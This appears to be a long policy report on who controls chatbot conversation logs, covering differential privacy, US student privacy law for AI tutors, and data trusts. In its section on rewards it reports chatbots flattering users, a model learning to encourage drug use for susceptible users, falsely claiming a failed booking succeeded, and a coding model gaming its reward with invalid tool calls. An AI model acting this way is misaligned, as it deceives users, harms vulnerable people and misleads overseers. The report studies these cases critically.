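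Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model trained without Ana's chats would guess Daniel's diagnosis. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding her chats could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the formula allows the chance to grow nearly 3,000-fold, so it no longer rules out even a chance close to 100%. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε therefore tells its users very little about how well their chats are protected.

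To provide this guarantee, the developer calculates how each user's chats would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) notes that the shrinking and the noise significantly distort the training of large models, and that quality still drops substantially when developers adjust only a small part of the model. Quality probably drops most on rare cases, because noise can easily drown out a drug reaction that only three users mention.

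The unit of protection matters as much as ε. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for instance, protects individual prompts. If Ana mentions Daniel in 40 prompts, an ε of 0.1 for each can add up to 4, which raises the multiplier from about 1.1 to 55. User-level privacy covers all 40 prompts at once, but it protects users, not the people they write about. If six colleagues write about Daniel, his effective ε is about six times each colleague's.

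How much protection a larger ε gives in practice has to be measured. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) called the answer for language models unclear, especially across fine-tuning methods. Even perfect protection of the model would not stop contractors, courts or hackers from reading the stored chats.

### How the choice of reward shapes a chatbot

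Whoever controls training also decides what counts as a good reply. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI believed the update had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

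Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But it had done well in automated tests, none of which measured flattery specifically, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. OpenAI admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

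The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolates the effect of one kind of feedback. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to receive a heart emoji. The strongest reward increased hearts by 28%, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages, but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

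The chatbot also became more cheerful and started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had learned to score farewells higher. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes repeated its goodbyes to users who were still talking.

The same kind of training that produces unnecessary goodbyes can produce much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use, and 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

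In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful examples, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected little or no change. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows that such targeting is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

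Later studies suggest that many real people also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Afterwards, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a flattering chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

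In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that people were persecuting them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A developer that trained on these ratings without other safeguards could make such chats more common.

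Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating. Composer learned to make invalid requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues' argument is more convincing for programming than for personal advice. A programmer usually finds out quickly when code doesn't work, while someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice may give the advice a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision months later.

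This is also a problem for consent. Meta trained its characters to increase engagement, and a user who agrees to "improve the model" might not agree to make it more habit-forming. Developers should therefore disclose which user signals they reward and why. They could do this without publishing any chats.

### Who is missing from the training data

Letting people opt out changes the makeup of the training data as well as shrinking it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users discuss their health with a chatbot. If half of them opt out of training but only a tenth of the other users do, people who discuss their health will be underrepresented in the data.

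| | Discuss health | Do not | Total | Share who discuss health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Opt out | 50 | 90 | 140 | 35.7% |
| Remain | 50 | 810 | 860 | 5.8% |

If everyone writes the same amount, health falls from 10% of the training data to 5.8%. Only 14% of users have opted out, but that includes half of those who discuss health. The resulting model might give worse answers to the people who had the best reasons to opt out.

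The developer could restore the original share by giving the remaining health chats more weight. This would work if the people who stayed were similar to those who left. But suppose 20 of the 100 have HIV, and 18 of them opt out, as do 32 of the other 80. People with HIV would fall from 20% of the health group to 4%, and giving all the health chats more weight wouldn't change that. Giving extra weight to chats from the two remaining people with HIV would make the model depend heavily on those chats and increase the risk that it memorises what they wrote.

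Losing whole groups of users can harm a model more than losing the same number of chats at random. Jin and colleagues compared two training sets of similar size and found that chats from 1,268 people produced a better model than chats from ten people. A developer can fill some gaps by paying patients or clinicians to write examples or by using donated chats, but it shouldn't make the opt-out harder to find.

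### For and against training on logs

Real conversations contain problems that a developer wouldn't think to test for, such as Grace's question about two medicines and a confused patient, or the flattery that OpenAI's tests missed. Results from Meta and Cursor suggest that training on chats can also make models more useful. People who opt out benefit from these improvements too, so developers have a reasonable argument for asking everyone to contribute.

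The main objections to training on chat logs concern exposure, market power and consent. Training creates extra copies of private conversations, shows some of them to annotators and may leave traces that nobody can delete. It can also strengthen the largest companies, because a popular chatbot collects more chats, which improve it and so attract more users. Leaving a default setting unchanged is also weak evidence of consent, as King and colleagues argue.

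How much an opt-in rule would limit developers depends on how many chats they need. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtained their improvements from just 14,000 conversations. If 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users opted in, the developer would have chats from a million people. Judging by that study, large developers would still have plenty to learn from, and a smaller competitor could also collect a useful set.

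These experiments used small models, though, and the strongest chatbots may need far more data to improve, especially on rare problems. Developers could settle this with their own data by training one version of a chatbot on chats from people who opted in and another on all the chats they are now allowed to use, then publishing the difference. Until a developer shows that opt-in data is clearly worse, the case for training by default is weak.

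### Training on logs kept for safety

For safety purposes, developers sometimes keep chats they couldn't otherwise use, including those from people who have opted out of training. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company applies.

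Suppose a classifier flags Grace's chat as a possible poisoning, and a reviewer finds it harmless. Using the chat to train a better poisoning classifier is close to the reason for keeping it. It could also help nurses like her, because classifiers need harmless examples to learn what not to flag. Using the same chat to improve the chatbot's tone has little to do with detecting poisonings, and this reuse is harder to justify because the chat contains her patient's health data.

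If developers could train their chatbots on anything they kept for safety, they would have a commercial reason to flag more chats and keep them longer. A clear rule would prevent this by letting developers use safety logs to train and test systems that detect misuse, but requiring separate permission to train a chatbot on them. Developers should store the training copies separately and give them their own deletion date. Otherwise, a chat that a developer promised to delete after 30 days could remain in a detection system's training set for years.

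Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is the difficult case because it serves safety but also changes a product that talks to the public and might repeat what it has learned. A developer can often avoid this problem by writing artificial examples of such requests. In 2025, Anthropic similarly trained classifiers on conversations that a model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A developer who trains on artificial examples could use the real chats only to check whether the training had worked.

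## How student privacy law divides control between schools, families and vendors

US law limited what schools could use student records for long before chatbots existed. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, covers schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, which includes nearly all public schools. It gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records. It also lets a school share those records with a vendor without asking parents, as long as the vendor uses them only for a job the school gave it.

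Suppose Maya, who is 12, uses a tutoring chatbot on her school laptop. Her school district pays a small firm for the chatbot, and the firm sends her messages to a developer's model through an API. During a lesson on fractions, Maya writes that her parents keep fighting and that she doesn't want to be here any more. The chatbot suggests that she talk to an adult she trusts. Afterwards, it notes in her profile that she is two years behind in maths.

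### When a vendor counts as a school official

Schools normally need a parent's written consent before releasing education records. The main exception is for "school officials", such as teachers and counsellors. The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) describes the rule change that explicitly extended this exception to contractors and other outside parties.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) sets out four conditions that the tutoring firm must meet under the current rules. The school must decide that the firm has a legitimate educational interest in the records. The firm must do work that the school would otherwise use its own employees to do. The school must directly control how the firm keeps and uses the records. The firm must use the records only for that work and not pass them on without permission.

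The Department of Education worried that the school official exception could become broad enough to defeat the rule. In a passage quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, it explained that vendors qualify because they are "acting for" the school, "not selling products and services". Most vendors do both. Tutoring is work a school would otherwise give its staff, so Maya's tutor probably qualifies. A company that wanted her chats to build a better chatbot for the public would not qualify.

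A school can meet the condition of direct control with a contract, and the department accepts that a vendor's standard terms of service are sometimes enough. A district that clicks "agree" on terms it had no part in writing may therefore meet the condition legally while having very little actual control.

The developer needs permission too. The school can authorise the firm to pass on Maya's messages only if the recipient itself fits one of FERPA's exceptions. Her father may have trouble finding out that either company has her chats. Schools must keep a list of most outsiders who receive a student's records, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this duty does not appear to cover school officials.

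A teacher who signs up for a chatbot on their own can break this arrangement by accident, even if the developer promises not to train on the data, because that promise doesn't put the developer under the school's control. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026, it promised not to train on what teachers typed and to align its protections for student data with FERPA. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Anthropic clarified in August that a teacher who uploads student work without the district's approval might still violate FERPA.

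### Whether a school "maintains" a chat

An education record must be directly related to a student, and the school, or someone acting for it, must "maintain" it. Maya's chat is plainly related to her, but it is harder to say whether the school maintains it.

The Supreme Court interpreted the word "maintain" in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002). A mother had objected to teachers having students mark each other's work and call out the grades. The Court ruled that these papers were not yet education records, because a student who marks a classmate's quiz does not maintain it. The justices said the word suggests a file kept in a records room or "on a permanent secure database". They limited their decision to peer grading and did not decide whether the papers become education records once a teacher has them.

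Lower courts have sometimes read the word "maintained" narrowly. In *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a federal court in California accepted that a school maintained only the emails about a student that it had printed and put in his file. The Department of Education takes a much broader view. In a March 2025 letter to schools, it rejected the idea that a document is exempt from inspection because it is not part of a student's "official" record.

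If the tutoring firm saves Maya's chats under her name for the school year, a court should treat them as education records, because they are much closer to a database than to a quiz on a classmate's desk. A chat that disappears when she closes the window probably isn't an education record. The status of the developer's copy is the least certain, because it may sit in an abuse monitoring log for 30 days under a scrambled identifier, and the developer keeps it partly for its own purposes.

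Under this definition, a school can easily avoid inspection by keeping nothing. Zero data retention would protect Maya from a data breach, but her father could not find out what the tutor told her.

### What Maya's father can inspect

If a parent asks for a student's chat log, the school has to produce it within 45 days, even if a vendor stores it. If the vendor deletes chats after 30 days, the log could be gone before the deadline, but federal rules forbid a school to destroy a record while a request to inspect it is outstanding. The school therefore has to tell the vendor to stop the deletion as soon as the request arrives.

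Maya's father can also challenge the note that she is two years behind in maths. If the school refuses to change it, he can ask for a hearing, and if he loses, he can add a statement to the record. Few users of consumer chatbots have a comparable way to contest a system's inferences about them. If Maya also wrote about a classmate, her father may see only the parts about Maya.

Inspection works less well for Maya herself, because one of her parents can now read what she told the tutor about them. FERPA has no general exception for things a child says in confidence, and Maya gets control of her records only when she turns 18 or starts college.

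The same conflict has led to a national dispute over students' gender identity. In January 2026 the Department of Education found that California's education department had violated FERPA by pressing schools to conceal students' gender support plans from parents. California then told its schools that parents may see such plans. In April the department made similar findings against four Kansas school districts. The NEA (2026), the largest US teachers' union, objected that those findings came from an advocacy group's complaints and that no parent had asked for a record.

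In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court partly reinstated an order against California's policies on what schools may withhold from parents. It did so while the case continued, because it thought the parents were likely to win on constitutional grounds. The case did not concern chatbots, but a student who asks an AI tutor about her gender, or about violence at home, leaves a written record, which a spoken conversation would not.

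Venzke told a House committee that privacy lets people seek help "without fear of retribution, judgment, or abuse". Some students fear these from a parent. Schools should at least warn students, before they start typing, that their parents and teachers may read the chat. An AI tutor that doesn't save personal remarks unrelated to the lesson would protect students better, though it would leave less evidence if it gave a student harmful advice.

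### Scanning for self-harm

The school can have the firm scan Maya's chats for signs of self-harm, since looking after students is part of a school's work. If the firm alerts the school counsellor, the information stays among people the school has authorised.

A school needs a different exception to tell the police or a hospital. It may disclose records without consent if it finds an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety. It can consider all the circumstances, and the Department of Education will defer to its decision if that decision has a rational basis. The school must then record what the threat was and whom it told. This exception depends on the school's judgement, so the contract should require the firm to send its alerts to a named person at the school rather than directly to the police.

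FERPA also bars a police officer on a school's threat assessment team from taking information from student records back to the police department unless another exception applies. But if a school's own police unit writes a report about Maya for law enforcement purposes and keeps it separately, that report is not an education record, so her father would have no right under FERPA to inspect it.

The tutor's own questions could also create legal problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions*, a companion law requires parental consent for certain surveys that reveal sensitive information about students or their families. Maya volunteered her remark, so it probably isn't covered. But if the tutor asked every student each Monday how things were at home, the school might need consent.

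Many districts pay companies such as Gaggle to scan students' school accounts. In August 2025 the Associated Press obtained figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly flagged students' pictures as nudity.

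A third of alerts being real is a very good rate for misuse monitoring. In the earlier example of a developer with 10 million daily requests, fewer than one flag in a hundred was real. But a false alarm harms a student more when the people who read it know her and can discipline her. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old in Tennessee who was arrested and jailed overnight after making an offensive joke in an online chat. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That number doesn't show whether the decisions were right, and some of the alerts may have saved lives.

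School monitoring software now covers chatbots. In October 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. Gaggle alerted the school's police officer, and the boy, who said he was joking, was arrested.

There is little evidence on whether this monitoring prevents suicides, and researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, found hardly any data in 2023 on its benefits or harms. The alerts also create another collection of private writing. When The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about depression and suicidal thoughts.

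Although FERPA does not require these steps, a school that scans students' chats should publish its number of false alarms, have a counsellor read each alert before anyone contacts the police, and delete alerts that turn out to be false.

### Training on Maya's chats

Under FERPA, a vendor that runs an AI tutor for a school can use students' chats only for the work the school gave it. That generally rules out selling the chats or reusing them for other purposes, such as training a chatbot for the public. Adjusting the tutor to teach those students better is easier to defend as part of that work. The Department of Education's main guidance on online services dates from 2014 and 2020, so it does not address chatbots that learn from their users.

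The restriction no longer applies if the firm removes everything that identifies a student. To do that properly, it has to consider what else people could reasonably find out and what it has released before. Sparks gives an example of how this can fail. A student uploads an essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and the writing shows signs of dyslexia. Separately, a teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Neither text includes a name, but together they could identify the child and reveal the disability and the divorce. Nobody has tested this on real student data, but AI agents have identified adults from similar clues.

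California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), passed in 2014, regulates vendors directly instead of through schools. It covers services designed, marketed and mainly used for primary and secondary schools. Vendors of these services may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students except for school purposes. They must delete the information if the school asks. More than 20 states have since passed similar laws.

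SOPIPA also allows a company to use students' information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. In 2014 this mostly meant fixing faults and seeing which lessons students abandoned. The tutoring firm could now argue that this permission covers training the tutor on Maya's chats, including her remark about her parents. But the law separately lets companies use de-identified information to improve other educational products, which suggests that the first permission has limits. California's legislature could settle this by stating whether "improving" includes training a model. SOPIPA excludes services for a general audience, so it would not apply if Maya did her homework on an ordinary ChatGPT account.

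The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. Parents can review the information, have it deleted and refuse further use, although the company may then stop serving the child. Most nonprofit organisations are exempt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate consent to disclose a child's information to a third party unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral. If the tutoring firm gave Maya's chats to the developer for training, general consent to use the tutor would not be enough.

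The rule regulates disclosure, however, and a company that trains its own model discloses nothing. If the developer sold the tutor directly to families, it could train on children's chats with ordinary parental consent, as long as it told parents about that purpose. The protection therefore depends on whether the same company owns the tutor and the model, which makes no difference to Maya. A better rule would require separate consent for training, whichever company does it.

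The amended rule also forbids companies to keep children's information indefinitely. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* requires them to publish a policy stating the purpose of keeping it, the business need and a timeframe for deleting it, but sets no maximum period. The Federal Trade Commission said a company could count the period from a child's last use of the service, so a company could keep the chats of a student who used the tutor every year for her whole time at school.

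Schools often consent on behalf of parents, which existing FTC guidance allows if the vendor uses the data only for education. The FTC proposed writing this practice into the rule, with limits, but postponed doing so to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning for FERPA. As a result, the rule gives little guidance on Maya's situation.

| Law | Whom it protects | Can the firm train its tutor on identifiable chats? | How long can it keep them? |
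|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Students at schools with federal education funding | Only if training is part of the work the school assigned | No fixed limit |
| SOPIPA | California school students | Perhaps, as "improving" its own service | Until the school asks for deletion |
| COPPA | Children under 13 | With consent, if it discloses that purpose | As long as the stated purpose requires, but not indefinitely |

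### What schools got by contract in 2026

Developers' education products mostly protect student data more than these laws require. OpenAI promises not to train on conversations in ChatGPT Edu, and Google promises the same for Gemini accounts that schools provide. But a district that relies on a vendor's standard terms has to accept any changes those terms allow the vendor to make.

In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a tougher agreement with Microsoft. It defines student data to include prompts, the chatbot's replies, memory files and keystrokes that could identify a student. The agreement's text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026), bars Microsoft from training on this data, with one narrow exception for safety. Microsoft must also report breaches within 72 hours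 and let districts export their data to a competitor. The AFT says districts can end their agreements and seek damages if a company breaks the rules.

Microsoft may still use de-identified usage data to fix faults and "improve products", but not to train AI. This separates product improvement from AI training, a distinction SOPIPA leaves unclear. The safety exception resembles a rule that lets developers train misuse detectors on safety logs, and both risk being broadened. Districts should ask Microsoft which data it has used under the exception and what it trained on that data.

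Sparks reports that the terms apply to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November, while Fortune (2026) describes them as enforceable once a district's agreement includes them. A district that wants to rely on the terms should check that its own contract includes them. According to Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, Anthropic signed a similar agreement on 10 November that covers its existing contracts with districts and lets schools control how long the company keeps data.

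Education Week (2026) reported in May that AI companies had been slow to accept the union's standards because they would have to change their products. The union should also keep in mind that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are its partners in a five-year, $23 million programme to train teachers, though its president, Randi Weingarten, says they have not tried to influence the curriculum.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks the agreement puts an unfair burden on schools. He told Common Dreams that legislators should have set standards that state attorneys general and private individuals could enforce. He is right that a contract protects only the districts that have it. State laws on AI in schools have often required less. Ohio, for example, required every public district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, which leaves each district to work out its own terms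 with vendors. New York City instead banned student use of AI tools for a year in its elementary, middle and most high schools.

### How the system has performed

In 2013 a nonprofit called inBloom, funded with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, offered to store student records for several states so that educational software could use them. FERPA allowed schools to join without parents' consent. Parents objected to a central database that could include disability and disciplinary records, and one state after another withdrew. After New York's legislature barred the state from sharing student data with such a service, inBloom announced in April 2014 that it would close.

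inBloom failed, with no known theft or misuse of its data, because schools had the legal power to share student records but had not persuaded families that they should. An employer or hospital that signs up for a chatbot on other people's behalf could make the same mistake.

The FTC alleged in 2023 that Edmodo, an online classroom platform, had used children's information for advertising without valid parental consent and had tried to pass its legal duties on to teachers through its terms of service. The settlement barred Edmodo from requiring students to hand over more data than an activity needs, and ordered it to delete any models or algorithms it had built from wrongly collected data. It also included a $6 million penalty, which the agency suspended because Edmodo could not pay. Edmodo had already closed its US service, so the order was useful as a warning to other companies but came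 too late for the children who had used the platform.

PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for thousands of districts, had a larger failure. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to enter its customer support system and copied records from schools across the United States and Canada. The hacker claimed to have data on 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. Some records contained Social Security numbers or medical information, and Toronto's went back to 1985. PowerSchool paid a ransom in exchange for a promise to delete the data, but in May 2025 extortionists used the stolen records to threaten individual districts.

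Those districts had direct control over the records under the law, but they couldn't see how PowerSchool protected its support system, and many had never made it delete the records of people who had left school decades earlier. A breach of tutoring logs would be worse, because students write things in them that no school would ask for on a form. Purpose limits don't prevent theft, so a contract also needs a deletion date and a right to inspect the vendor's security.

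In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued his university for telling state officials about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him, a disclosure that kept him from becoming a teacher. The Supreme Court ruled that FERPA gave him no right to sue. If the tutoring firm sold Maya's chats, her father could complain to the Department of Education but could not sue under FERPA.

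The department can cut off a school's federal money, but that would hurt the students it is trying to protect. No school is known to have lost its funding in FERPA's first 50 years. The department can also bar a vendor that improperly passes on a school's records from receiving more of them for at least five years. That penalty falls on the vendor rather than the students, though a large vendor can survive losing one school. The recent gender identity cases show that the department can act quickly, but that enforcement depends on the priorities of whoever is in office.

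### What other conversation logs could borrow

The table compares Maya's log with the one Ana creates when she writes to Daniel from her work account.

| Power | Maya's tutoring log | Ana's work log |
|---|---|---|
| Store | The firm, under the school's direction | OpenAI and the employer |
| Read | School staff who need it, the firm for its assigned work, and her father | Authorised staff at the employer, and Ana while she has the account |
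| Delete | The school | The employer |
| Disclose | The school, with a parent's consent or under an exception | The employer |
| Move | The school | The employer |
| Train on | The firm, only within its assigned work or after removing identities | OpenAI, if the employer opts in |

The purpose limit, under which a vendor may use a log only for the work its customer assigned, would transfer easily because it makes as much sense for a hospital as for a school. Experience with SOPIPA suggests that such a rule should name model training explicitly, because companies will otherwise count training as "improvement".

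Making one institution answer for its vendors is also worth copying, for the same reason as in Priya's case. Maya's father knows the school but may never have heard of the developer. The institution's contract with the vendor has to let it get the log quickly and stop any deletion.

Under FERPA, a school that receives a subpoena for a student's records must usually notify the family before handing them over, so the family can object. Many federal courts also require whoever wants the records to show a genuine need that outweighs the student's privacy. Notifying everyone whose chats were in the publishers' sample of 20 million might have been impractical, but courts could apply that stricter test to chatbot logs without contacting anyone.

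The largest difficulty in applying this model to adults is that FERPA gives the school most of the power on the assumption that the school acts in the child's interest. Maya may doubt that if a false alarm brings the police to her classroom, and an employee has much better reason to doubt it of an employer. Ana's employer could search her chats for signs that she is looking for another job, and Daniel's employer could use Ana's letter to decide whether to keep him.

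Workers therefore need rights against the institution as well as its vendor. Ana should be able to inspect her own log without relying on an account her employer can close, and Daniel should be able to see what it contains about him. Employers should also not be allowed to use logs collected for security in decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal, except in cases of serious misconduct. FERPA offers no model for that restriction, since it lets school staff see any record they need for their work, including disciplinary work.

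The other weakness is that a single district has little bargaining power. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and few of them could have persuaded Microsoft on their own to change its terms. A national union negotiated for months to get terms that any district can now use. Small employers and clinics could also bargain together, perhaps through trade associations, but people who use a chatbot on a personal account have no school, employer or union to negotiate for them.

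## How a data trust could hold conversation logs

Ana has no union to negotiate the terms of her personal ChatGPT account, but she could join other users in a data trust. Its trustees would manage data, or rights over data, for the members and owe them a legal duty of loyalty. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) explains how this could work for personal data in general, from medical records to supermarket loyalty cards.

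### Pooled rights and loyal trustees

In a trust, one person holds something valuable, such as a house or a bank account, and must manage it for someone else's benefit. Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to hold the rights of access, erasure and portability that people have under the GDPR. People seldom use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than 15 years. Trustees who act for a million people would also have the bargaining power that one user lacks.

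The trustees owe members undivided loyalty. They can take a salary, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can intervene. Delacroix and Lawrence, like Khan and Pozen, doubt that a company can be loyal to users while profiting from their data, so they want trustees who are independent of the company.

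They also want many trusts with different aims, so that people can choose one and later switch. One might share data freely for medical research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might refuse almost all requests for data. Ana could leave a trust if she disliked its decisions, as long as the new trust could get her data and the old trust's partners had to stop using it.

### Cooperatives, contracts and registered intermediaries

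People use "data trust" for several different arrangements, and the differences matter most when something goes wrong. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, acknowledges the confusion over the term in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?*

| Arrangement | Who decides about Ana's chats | What they owe her | What she can do if they fail her |
|---|---|---|---|
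| Legal data trust | Independent trustees, under the trust's written terms | Undivided loyalty | Ask a court to intervene |
| Data cooperative | The members and the board they elect | A vote, and whatever the cooperative's rules promise | Vote against the board, or leave |
| Contract-based "trust" | The organisations that signed the contract | Whatever the contract promises her, which may be nothing | Often very little, unless she signed it too |
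| Registered intermediary in the EU | Ana, or the company that holds the data | Neutrality, and help in her best interest when she exercises her rights | Complain to the national authority |

A cooperative gives Ana more say than a trust does, but its members could vote to license everyone's chats for training. Trustees making the same decision would also have to consider the minority it might harm. A trust can still give members some say if its terms require trustees to consult them regularly.

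The contract-based version became popular in Britain after a 2017 government review of the AI industry. The review used "data trust" to mean a standard set of terms under which organisations share data with companies that build AI. Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that this has anything in common with a legal trust. Ana's employer and OpenAI could set up such a "trust" for her work chats without asking her.

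### The 2019 pilots

The ODI ran three pilots with British government funding between December 2018 and March 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one examined whether a trust could make wildlife video and audio easier to share, to help reduce illegal trade, and another looked at food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, considered data on energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars.

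The ODI reported "huge demand" to explore data trusts, and DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts* reports that most participants were enthusiastic. But the pilots lasted only about four months and studied whether a trust would help, so they provide little evidence of how trustees behave once a company wants something from them. Most of the data was also much less private than a conversation with an AI about depression.

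One lesson from the pilots does fit conversation logs well. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* concludes that a trust may be most valuable when many people provide data, the data has many possible uses, and people disagree about those uses. Such a trust needs a decision procedure that people accept even when a decision goes against them.

### The trust that Toronto abandoned

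In 2017 the public agency Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district on the city's lakeshore. Sensors in the district's streets and buildings would collect data. A year later, after public criticism, Sidewalk proposed that an independent "civic data trust" approve the collection and use of this data.

The proposal soon lost support. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner advising Sidewalk, resigned in October 2018. She wanted every company to remove identifying details as soon as it collected data, but Sidewalk said the trust would decide whether other companies had to. In 2019 Sidewalk renamed the body the Urban Data Trust and conceded it was not a trust in the legal sense. Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk dropped the trust plan that October, leaving oversight to public authorities. Sidewalk abandoned the whole project in May 2020,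 citing economic uncertainty.

The Toronto case suggests that people distrust an oversight body designed by the company it is supposed to oversee. A data trust for ChatGPT users would probably get a similar reception if OpenAI announced it and wrote its rules. Toronto is not evidence that trustees fail, because the trust there never made a decision.

### Europe's register of data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates companies that connect people who have data with people who want to use it. These intermediaries can charge for the service, but they may not sell the data or build their own products from it. They must run the service through a separate legal entity.

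The EU expected 100 to 150 intermediaries. The European Commission counted 27 in its 2025 staff paper on the Digital Omnibus. By May 2026, its public register listed 33, of which 22 were in France or the Netherlands.

National governments caused some of the delay. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states that had not notified it of an authority to supervise intermediaries, and six still had not done so in November 2025. The intermediaries complained mainly about money. The neutrality rules limit how they can make data more useful, such as by combining or analysing it, and the intermediaries struggle to earn enough from just passing it on.

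The Omnibus would repeal the Act and move much of its content into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity. The Commission estimates that this would attract 21 to 36 more intermediaries, but it calculated the increase from a base of 150. Only 33 are on the register, and the same percentages applied to that number give five to eight more.

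The Commission concedes that its plan could weaken oversight and users' trust, though it expects little effect while the market is small. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the Omnibus as a whole shifts control towards companies that hold data. For chatbot users, the requirement for a separate legal entity is worth keeping, because without it a developer could train on people's chats and offer to manage them "in trust" through the same company.

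The Act remains in force while the EU negotiates. A joint draft by two European Parliament committees added new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely on the package in October.

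The Act also created a register for nonprofit organisations that collect donated data for the public good. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes one of them, DATALOG in Barcelona, which lets people donate data for research on cities. Approved researchers can work with real data on its server but cannot copy it elsewhere. The Commission has since dropped its plan to write a rulebook for such organisations because so few had registered, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

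### Health data

Health data has the longest record of shared control. Several intermediaries on the EU register work in health, including Health DataTrust in France, Health-RI in the Netherlands and Weber Economía y Salud in Spain. Weber mostly connects organisations that hold health data with those that want to analyse it, though individuals can also offer their own. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA was founded in 2015 to let patients store copies of their health data and decide which studies could use them.

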